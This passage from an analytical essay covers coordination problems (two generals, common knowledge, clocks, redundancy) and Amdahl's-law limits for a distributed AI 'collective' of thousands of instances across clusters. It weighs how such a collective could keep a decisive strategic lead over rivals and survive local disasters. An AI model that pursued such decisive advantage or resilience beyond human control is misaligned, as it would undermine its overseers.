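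The sender of the last confirmation remains in doubt, however many the generals send. Suppose a method guarantees that they attack together, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it works. The sender of the last message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived. The receiver must then attack even if it did not arrive, because the method never lets one general attack alone. The method would therefore work with one message fewer, which is a contradiction. The smallest number cannot be zero either, because B has no reason to attack without a message. Any method that is certain to prevent a lone attack therefore prevents every attack.

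The generals need common knowledge of the attack, which means that both know about it, both know that they both know, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* describes this as having to learn an infinite collection of new facts, and each delivered message adds only one level of knowledge.

Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can be lost, no method can guarantee that when one general attacks, the other will attack too, even at a later time. Reliable delivery is still not enough for a simultaneous attack if a message may arrive at once or a second later and nobody knows which. Each further level of knowledge then takes another second, so the generals never reach them all.

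A shared clock removes this uncertainty. If a message states when it was sent and everyone knows that messages take at most a second to arrive, then one second after that time, it is common knowledge that the message was sent. Real clocks never agree perfectly, but if they differ by no more than 10 ms, clusters that act at an agreed clock time will act within 10 ms of each other, which is close enough for nearly any practical purpose.

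Prior agreement helps because the proof assumes that the generals start with no plan and do nothing unless a message arrives. Generals who agreed a week earlier to attack at dawn on Friday do not need the messenger. Clocks and prior agreement can replace messages whenever the action depends only on the time.

They cannot replace messages about something new. Suppose that at 11:55 on Friday the hub finds a fault in the new format and cancels the switch. Any cluster that misses the cancellation will switch anyway. The hub could instead require a final signal to proceed, but then any cluster that misses the signal will keep the old format. If each of ten clusters has a 99% chance of receiving the last message, at least one will miss it about 10% of the time, and the clusters will end up doing different things under either rule.

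The rules differ most when every link fails. All clusters switch if the rule is to switch unless they receive a message not to, but none does if the rule is to wait for a signal. A collective should choose the rule whose mistakes would do less harm.

Sending each message several times makes mistakes rarer. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all three of three copies is one in a million, although a cut cable would stop them all. Setting the deadline for changes an hour before the action leaves more time to resend messages, but the collective then has to act on information that is an hour old.

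### Are the inseparable steps the decisive ones?

Most of the work in these tasks can be spread out, but a lasting lead may depend on the small part that cannot. Bostrom makes one version of this argument when he suggests that some strategic thinking has no separately checkable steps. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar argument about science. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to tenfold.

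Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 for routine work and 10 for insights, and a collective does the routine work 100 times faster. The project then takes 10.9 days, and insights account for 92% of that time. As a collective gets faster at work that can be split, its progress depends more on work that can't be. The 90/10 division is an assumption, and the true shares probably differ greatly between fields.

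This argument is weaker against the hybrid than it first appears, because a sequential step does not necessarily need many agents. If one instance can produce an insight, it can do so at any site, and a collective in a single building would face the same limit. Distance hurts only when a step needs more agents in close contact than one cluster can hold.

Current evidence suggests that such steps are rare. In Wang's experiments, single teams got worse as they grew from 64 to 100 agents. Each site in a ten-site collective of 10,000 has room for 1,000, so one cluster seems large enough for any close teamwork that today's models do well. But those experiments used tasks that a program could score, which excludes most strategic judgement. Trammell also expects better coordination tools to let larger groups work together. If the best team size rose to 5,000, a collective with 1,000 instances per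 site would be at a disadvantage against a rival with one large site.

A decisive step assigned to one cluster can be lost in a local disaster, but if the step is small, the collective can protect it by repeating it in several clusters. If producing a plan takes 100 agents, three clusters can each work on it, using a total of 3% of the 10,000 instances. If each cluster has an independent 80% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one finishes is 99.2%. The clusters may produce different plans, so the collective needs to decide in advance how it will choose between them.

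The reply fails when the decisive step is an experiment that needs more chips than any one cluster has and cannot be split the way training can. It also fails if nobody recognizes the decisive step early enough to put the right agents together. For example, the circular dependencies in Bun were harder than expected, even though Sumner had tried to remove them before the port began.

The reply seems convincing for research and long-term planning, where one cluster can finish its thinking before the others need the result. It is much less convincing for a fast contest, where the planning cluster needs fresh reports from every site and the other sites need each new plan before the opponent makes it obsolete.
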